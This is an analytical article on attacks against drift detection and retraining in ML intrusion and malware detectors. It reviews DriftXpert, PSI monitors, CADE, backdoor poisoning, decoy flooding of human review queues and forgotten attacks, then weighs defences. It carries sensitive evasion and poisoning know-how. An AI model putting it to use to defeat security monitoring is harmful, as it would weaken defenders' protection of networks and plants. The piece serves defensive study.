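### A drift test in detail

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang et al., 2026) proposes DriftXpert, a system whose drift test needs no labels. Its detector is a neural network that converts a flow's features into a list of numbers, z, and uses z to classify the flow as benign or attack. Traffic unlike the training data tends to produce unusual values of z, and the test looks for these.

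1. A standard clustering method, K-means, groups the z values of older flows into K clusters, each with a centre. Zha and colleagues recommend one to three clusters per label.
2. For each flow, the test computes D, the squared distance from z to the centre of its cluster.
3. It sets a limit at mean(D) + α·sd(D), using the older flows. The operator can adjust α.
4. It counts the share of flows beyond this limit, called outliers, in the recent and in the older traffic. The outlier ratio is the recent share divided by the older share.
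5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold T, the system reports drift and starts an update.

Zha and colleagues tried the test on four artificial shifts built from CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor. Two of the shifts introduced new kinds of attack, which raised the share of outliers from 2.4% to 20.1% in one cluster of the 2017 data (a ratio of 8.3) and from 0.5% to 61% in a cluster of the 2018 data (a ratio of 117). All four trials contained a shift, so the results don't show how often the test would raise a false alarm on ordinary traffic.

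The paper acknowledges that attackers may exploit drift, for example by imitating a harmless change in traffic, but its threat model excludes adversarial drift. The experiments therefore include no attacker who tries to manipulate the test.

A short calculation suggests that an attacker needs far less traffic to cause a false drift alarm than to hide a real shift. Suppose 2% of older flows are outliers and the alarm threshold T, the ratio of the recent outlier share to the older one, is 2. An attacker can double the outlier share by supplying about 2% of recent traffic as odd-looking flows. If a real shift has raised the share to 6%, the attacker must dilute it to 4% to hide the shift, which requires supplying a third of all recent traffic as ordinary-looking flows.

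An intruder who needs only a few flows may not have to hide anything, because these barely change the share of outliers.

The test is also weak when the older data contain no outliers, because the method then replaces the zero in the denominator with 1. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1, even if every recent flow is an outlier. Zha and colleagues argue that this does not affect drift detection. But a defender who applies the test to each cluster separately would miss any shift confined to a cluster without earlier outliers.

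### Evasion that leaves a small drift signal

*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines whether an attacker can evade a classifier without alerting a drift monitor. It uses BODMAS, a data set of malicious and harmless Windows programs, not network traffic. BODMAS describes each program by 2,381 features, and the paper's neural network classified over 95% of test programs correctly.

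The drift monitor compares the classifier's scores for two sets of programs. It sorts the scores into bins and computes the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (c − r)·ln(c/r)

Here r is the share of original malware in a bin, and c is the share of altered malware in that bin. A PSI above 0.25 is a large shift by a common rule of thumb.

The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier and could change each feature by up to a set number of standard deviations. In some tests, the attacker also had to keep the altered programs similar to the originals. Acharya and Zhang measured similarity by the distance between the original and altered features, the change in the features' relative sizes (KL divergence), and the difference between a whole batch of altered programs and the originals (maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD).

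| Similarity requirement | Evaded / PSI, changes up to 0.05 | Evaded / PSI, changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% / 0.328 | 72.0% / 0.511 |
| KL divergence | 17.7% / 0.245 | 52.7% / 0.378 |
| MMD | 17.4% / 0.223 | 58.5% / 0.299 |
| Distance | 2.9% / 0.067 | 3.1% / 0.076 |

In these tests, an attacker who had to stay below a PSI of 0.25 could get about 18% of the malware past the classifier. The 3% in the last row may not represent any successful evasion. Acharya and Zhang counted all altered malware that the classifier labelled harmless, including any it would have missed without the alterations, and a classifier with this accuracy could easily miss 3%.

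The paper concludes that MMD makes the attack more conspicuous. This was true of the smallest changes tested, 0.0005 standard deviations, but at 0.1 standard deviations the attacker evaded more often and caused less drift with MMD than with KL divergence.

The experiment gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because in practice the attacker cannot change most of these features without breaking the program. It also gives the defender one, because the monitor compares original malware with a set that consists entirely of altered malware. A live monitor has to compare all traffic, and attacks are usually a small part of it.

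This dilution reduces PSI roughly with the square of the attacker's share of traffic. Suppose 90% of ordinary flows get a low score and 10% a high one, while a group of attack flows has the opposite proportions. The PSI between the attack flows and ordinary traffic is 3.5. If the attack flows make up 1% of all traffic, the PSI between all traffic and ordinary traffic is only 0.0007. Calculating PSI for all traffic on a link would therefore rarely reveal a small attack, even if the attacker did not try to keep the drift signal low.

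### Keeping attacks out of human review

A drift detector can also rank individual examples so that analysts can inspect the most unusual ones. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot) studies this arrangement, again with malware files. The defender uses a neural network to classify files and a separate drift detector to rank them. Analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files and block any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malicious file harmless and the file is not among those 500.

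The study tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) trained to place files of the same class close together. CADE then measures how far a file lies from the centre of the nearest class. The tested version of Transcendent measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes and compares this distance with those of the training files.

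The attacker knew a random 10% of the training files and practised on a substitute model. The attacker could increase feature values but not decrease them, so that the files would still work. On the Windows files, which came from BODMAS, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, whereas Acharya and Zhang's attacker could change all of them.

Larger changes to a file usually help an attacker evade a classifier. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, which averaged each result over 30 runs, larger changes could reduce the overall success rate against CADE, because they moved the file away from the centre of the harmless class and into the queue for review. Large changes remained effective against Transcendent, because it may treat a file far on the harmless side of the boundary as a typical harmless file.

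They also tested a form of poisoning called a backdoor. The attacker added a fixed pattern to harmless files and uploaded them to a platform from which the defender collects training data. Because the files were harmless, their labels were correct. Retraining was meant to teach the classifier to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, so that the attacker could then add it to malware.

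Adding more poison sometimes made the attack on CADE less successful. CADE's autoencoder has to reconstruct every poisoned file accurately, but the space near the centre of the harmless class was too small to keep them all distinct. The autoencoder therefore moved files with the pattern further out, where they looked more drifted. To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang and colleagues added only the attacker's samples to the training data, so their experiment doesn't show how much poison an attacker would need when other new files are added too.

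Both attacks have plausible counterparts on a network. An attacker could send harmless flows with a distinctive sequence of packet sizes and later use the same sequence in an attack. CADE also works on network traffic. Yang, Guo and colleagues' *CADE* evaluates it on both network intrusion detection and Android malware. But the attacks' success rates may not carry over, because an attacker often can't change a flow's features one at a time.

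Human review also scales poorly to network traffic. The 500 inspected files were 8% of the 6,212 new Windows files, and 8% of a million flows would be 80,000. If analysts can inspect only 500 flows, an attacker could fill the queue with 500 strange but harmless ones.

### Labels from the model itself

Analysts can label only a few flows, so some systems train partly on pseudo-labels, which an existing model assigns. In *INSOMNIA*, Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) describe an intrusion detector that updates its model continuously. To speed up updates, it uses active learning, in which the system selects the examples it would learn most from. It also estimates labels to reduce the work of labelling. They evaluated the detector with an adapted version of TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors on data in chronological order, and found that accounting for drift is vital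 for effective detection. That result concerns natural drift, not an attacker who tries to influence the labels.

Pseudo-labels further help an attacker who has already evaded the detector. Suppose the detector classifies 90 attack flows as benign, along with 10 benign flows that have similar features. If the system uses these predictions as training labels, its next training set contains 100 examples with these features labeled benign, which makes the new model even more likely to accept such flows. If an analyst later discovers ten of the attacks and corrects their labels, the 90 examples still labeled benign outnumber the corrected ones.

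An attacker can also influence the model with attack traffic that gets the correct label. Suppose a simple classifier assigns each flow to the class with the nearer average. If benign flows average 0 on some feature and attacks average 10, the boundary is at 5. To get an attack with a value of 6 classified as benign, the attacker has to move the boundary past 6.

If a million benign flows arrive during training, the attacker would need about 667,000 flows with values just under 5, all pseudo-labelled as benign, to move the benign average far enough. But if the training data contains only 100 attacks, 34 conspicuous decoy attacks with a value of 18 have the same effect by raising the attack average to 12. The bound that Kloft and Laskov proved for benign traffic doesn't protect against this, because the attack class contains only attacks and the attacker can easily supply a quarter of them.

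The decoys raise alarms, but an attacker can send them from expendable machines. A neural network would probably react less to them than this classifier does, since examples already far on the attack side of its boundary have little effect on training. Analysts who check every label would still find nothing wrong with the decoys.

### Updates that erase old attacks

A neural network trained only on new examples may lose the ability to recognise old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Several systems are designed to prevent it.

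OWAD (2023), the subject of Han's talk *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, was designed for neural anomaly detectors. These detectors reconstruct each input or predict the next event, and raise an alarm if the error is large. OWAD detects shifts in normal behaviour without labels, explains them and adapts the model. It limits how much it changes the parameters that matter most for what the model has already learned. Its developers tested it on three security applications and reported that it adapted better than earlier methods with less labelling.

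*Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes SSF, a system that keeps representative new samples and discards outdated ones. A-NIDS, an earlier system by Zha and colleagues, generates imitations of old traffic and mixes them with the new data.

DriftXpert keeps no old traffic. It freezes the network's first layer and trains the rest to classify the new flows while keeping their z values close to those the old model would produce. It also averages the old and new weights:

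W = β·W(old) + (1 − β)·W(new)

The training requires true labels for the new flows, so only the drift test works without them.

Zha and colleagues compared these methods on shifts in which new kinds of attack appeared. The table gives the share of old and new attacks that each model detected after its update.

| Method | 2017 data: old / new | 2018 data: old / new |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on new data | 10.4% / 98.3% | 9.8% / 96.4% |
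| The same with the first layer frozen | 24.4% / 97.0% | 85.7% / 96.1% |
| OWAD | 80.4% / 35.7% | 1.4% / 1.1% |
| A-NIDS | 64.3% / 98.4% | 70.1% / 98.0% |
| SSF | 99.0% / 57.0% | 98.9% / 59.6% |
| DriftXpert | 75.4% / 98.8% | 80.7% / 96.8% |

No method did well on everything. On the 2018 data, the model with its first layer frozen detected more of the old attacks than DriftXpert, but it also flagged 21% of the old benign traffic, compared with 1% for DriftXpert. On the 2017 data, DriftXpert missed a quarter of the old attacks. OWAD may have done badly partly because it was built for changes in normal traffic, while here the attacks changed. Zha and colleagues split the recordings by distribution and not by date, so the comparison doesn't test the methods on later traffic.

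The first row is the most useful to an attacker. Odd-looking traffic could trigger a drift alarm, and if the defender then updated the model using only recent data, it might no longer recognise an attack that it used to detect reliably. The attacker would only need to avoid using that attack while the defender collected the training data. Zha and colleagues list forgetting as a threat because known attacks could then bypass detection, but they did not test an attacker who deliberately triggers an update.

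### Neural detectors on industrial sensors

The results for neural detectors don't all favour the attacker. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison autoencoders that monitor industrial plants. The detector learns how readings such as water levels and pump states normally change together, and it retrains periodically on new readings that raised no alarm. The attacker knows the detector completely and can falsify sensor readings, but the detector and the plant's controller receive the same false values. A typical attack reports a low water level in a full tank, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

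Two methods generated the poison. The first moved the false readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack, always taking the largest step that raised no alarm. The second reversed the training process mathematically to calculate which readings would make the planned attack look most normal.

Kravchik and Shabtai tested two methods of poisoning a neural detector. Both worked on some artificial signals. But on SWaT, a data set from a scaled-down water treatment plant, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they selected. They concluded that neural detectors of physical processes are more robust to poisoning than those in areas such as malware detection.

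An extended study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), largely reversed this result. It covered seven of the ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. The researchers recreated these attacks on recordings of normal operation instead of using the recorded attacks, and each detector modelled only the three or four signals that the attack affected. In the tests on artificial signals, they also halved the signals' range but kept the alarm threshold at 0.2, so the detector tolerated deviations twice as large relative to that range. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which change mattered most.

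When the detector examined two readings at a time, the step-by-step method succeeded for all seven attacks, using 1 to 11 poison samples for each, where a sample is a whole sequence of false readings. When the detector examined 30 readings at a time, the method still succeeded for six attacks but used 5 to 39 samples for each. Poisoning also worked on two other water-system data sets in most settings.

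Because a working plant reacts to false readings and a recording can't, Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant whose controllers responded to the poison. They had to build one model to predict these responses and another to predict when the plant would shut down. All four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poison samples. Without poison, the attacks had caused 73 to 349 alerts. With poison, three caused none, and the fourth caused 71, too late to prevent the shutdown.

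The attacker's knowledge of the detector was important. Kravchik and colleagues calculated poison for an autoencoder and tested it against a detector with a different neural architecture. The poison reduced that detector's error on the planned attack, but it failed in all 70 tests.

It is unclear whether traffic detectors would be easier or harder to poison than detectors for industrial plants. Physical laws tie a plant's readings together, so a false water level can contradict the pump and valve readings. Traffic has fewer such constraints, which might make poisoning easier. But benign traffic keeps arriving alongside the poison and counteracts its effect on the detector, whereas an attacker who controls a plant sensor supplies all of its readings.

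None of these experiments attacked a detector in operation. Kravchik and colleagues used a simulator because a thorough study needs hundreds or thousands of runs, which would be expensive on a real plant and could cause overheating or overflows. Zha and colleagues collected several months of real traffic in early 2026 from a company with millions of users. Those recordings can show how DriftXpert handles new attacks and changing benign traffic, but not an attacker who tries to steer its updates.

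### Defences and their costs

A defender can test every new model on a trusted set of old attacks before using it, which would immediately expose severe forgetting. If the old model detected 95 of 100 stored attacks and the new one detects only ten, the defender can keep the old one. Zha and colleagues assume that old traffic is unavailable because it takes up space and contains private information, but a small set of attacks recorded on a test network would avoid both problems.

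A set of stored attacks does not reveal a backdoor, because those attacks lack the attacker's pattern. A set of normal data may not help either. Kravchik and colleagues required their poisoned data to leave the detector's response to normal data unchanged, so a defender who checked for new false alarms would find none.

Trusted data can also serve as a fixed reference for the drift test. Suppose a measurement follows a Gaussian distribution and an attacker shifts its mean by 0.1 standard deviations a week. The test counts values more than two standard deviations above the reference week's mean as outliers, and raises an alarm when the share of outliers reaches twice that of the reference week. If the reference is always the previous week, the ratio is 1.26 every time and the test never raises an alarm. If the reference remains the original week, the ratio reaches 2.4 in the fourth week. But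 harmless drift also accumulates against a fixed reference, so the defender has more drift alarms to investigate.

Delaying updates gives analysts time to discover an attack and remove its traffic from the training data, but it also keeps an older model in use. For the classifiers on the Czech research network, a four-week delay would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points. Keeping the retraining schedule secret offers limited protection. Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker can estimate the longest plausible interval between updates and wait at least that long between poison samples.

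The defender can also limit how much each update changes the model, as DriftXpert does by averaging old and new weights. If the old weights count for 90% of each average and poisoned data keep producing the same new weights, the model moves more than halfway to those new weights in seven updates. The limit slows adaptation to legitimate changes by the same amount, so it is most useful when the defender uses the extra time to check for poisoning.

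Human review prevents the model from training on its own mistakes, but it doesn't stop correctly labeled poison, such as the backdoor files in the Toronto study or the decoy attacks in the example above. To catch it, analysts would have to ask why somebody sent the traffic as well as whether it is an attack. Reserving part of their time for randomly chosen flows would at least prevent decoys from filling the whole queue.

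Lowering the alarm threshold was surprisingly effective for the industrial detectors. Kravchik and colleagues found that on SWaT they could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false positives, and that at lower thresholds the attack needed more poison or became impossible. This worked because the original threshold was well above the scores of normal data, which may not be true on a busy network.

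They also ran two detectors in parallel, one examining two readings at a time and the other 22. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poison samples to defeat the first alone, 5 to defeat the second alone and 62 to defeat both. If the plant retrained once a day and accepted one poison sample each time, the attack would take two months instead of about a week. Ordinary drift over those two months may make the poison ineffective.
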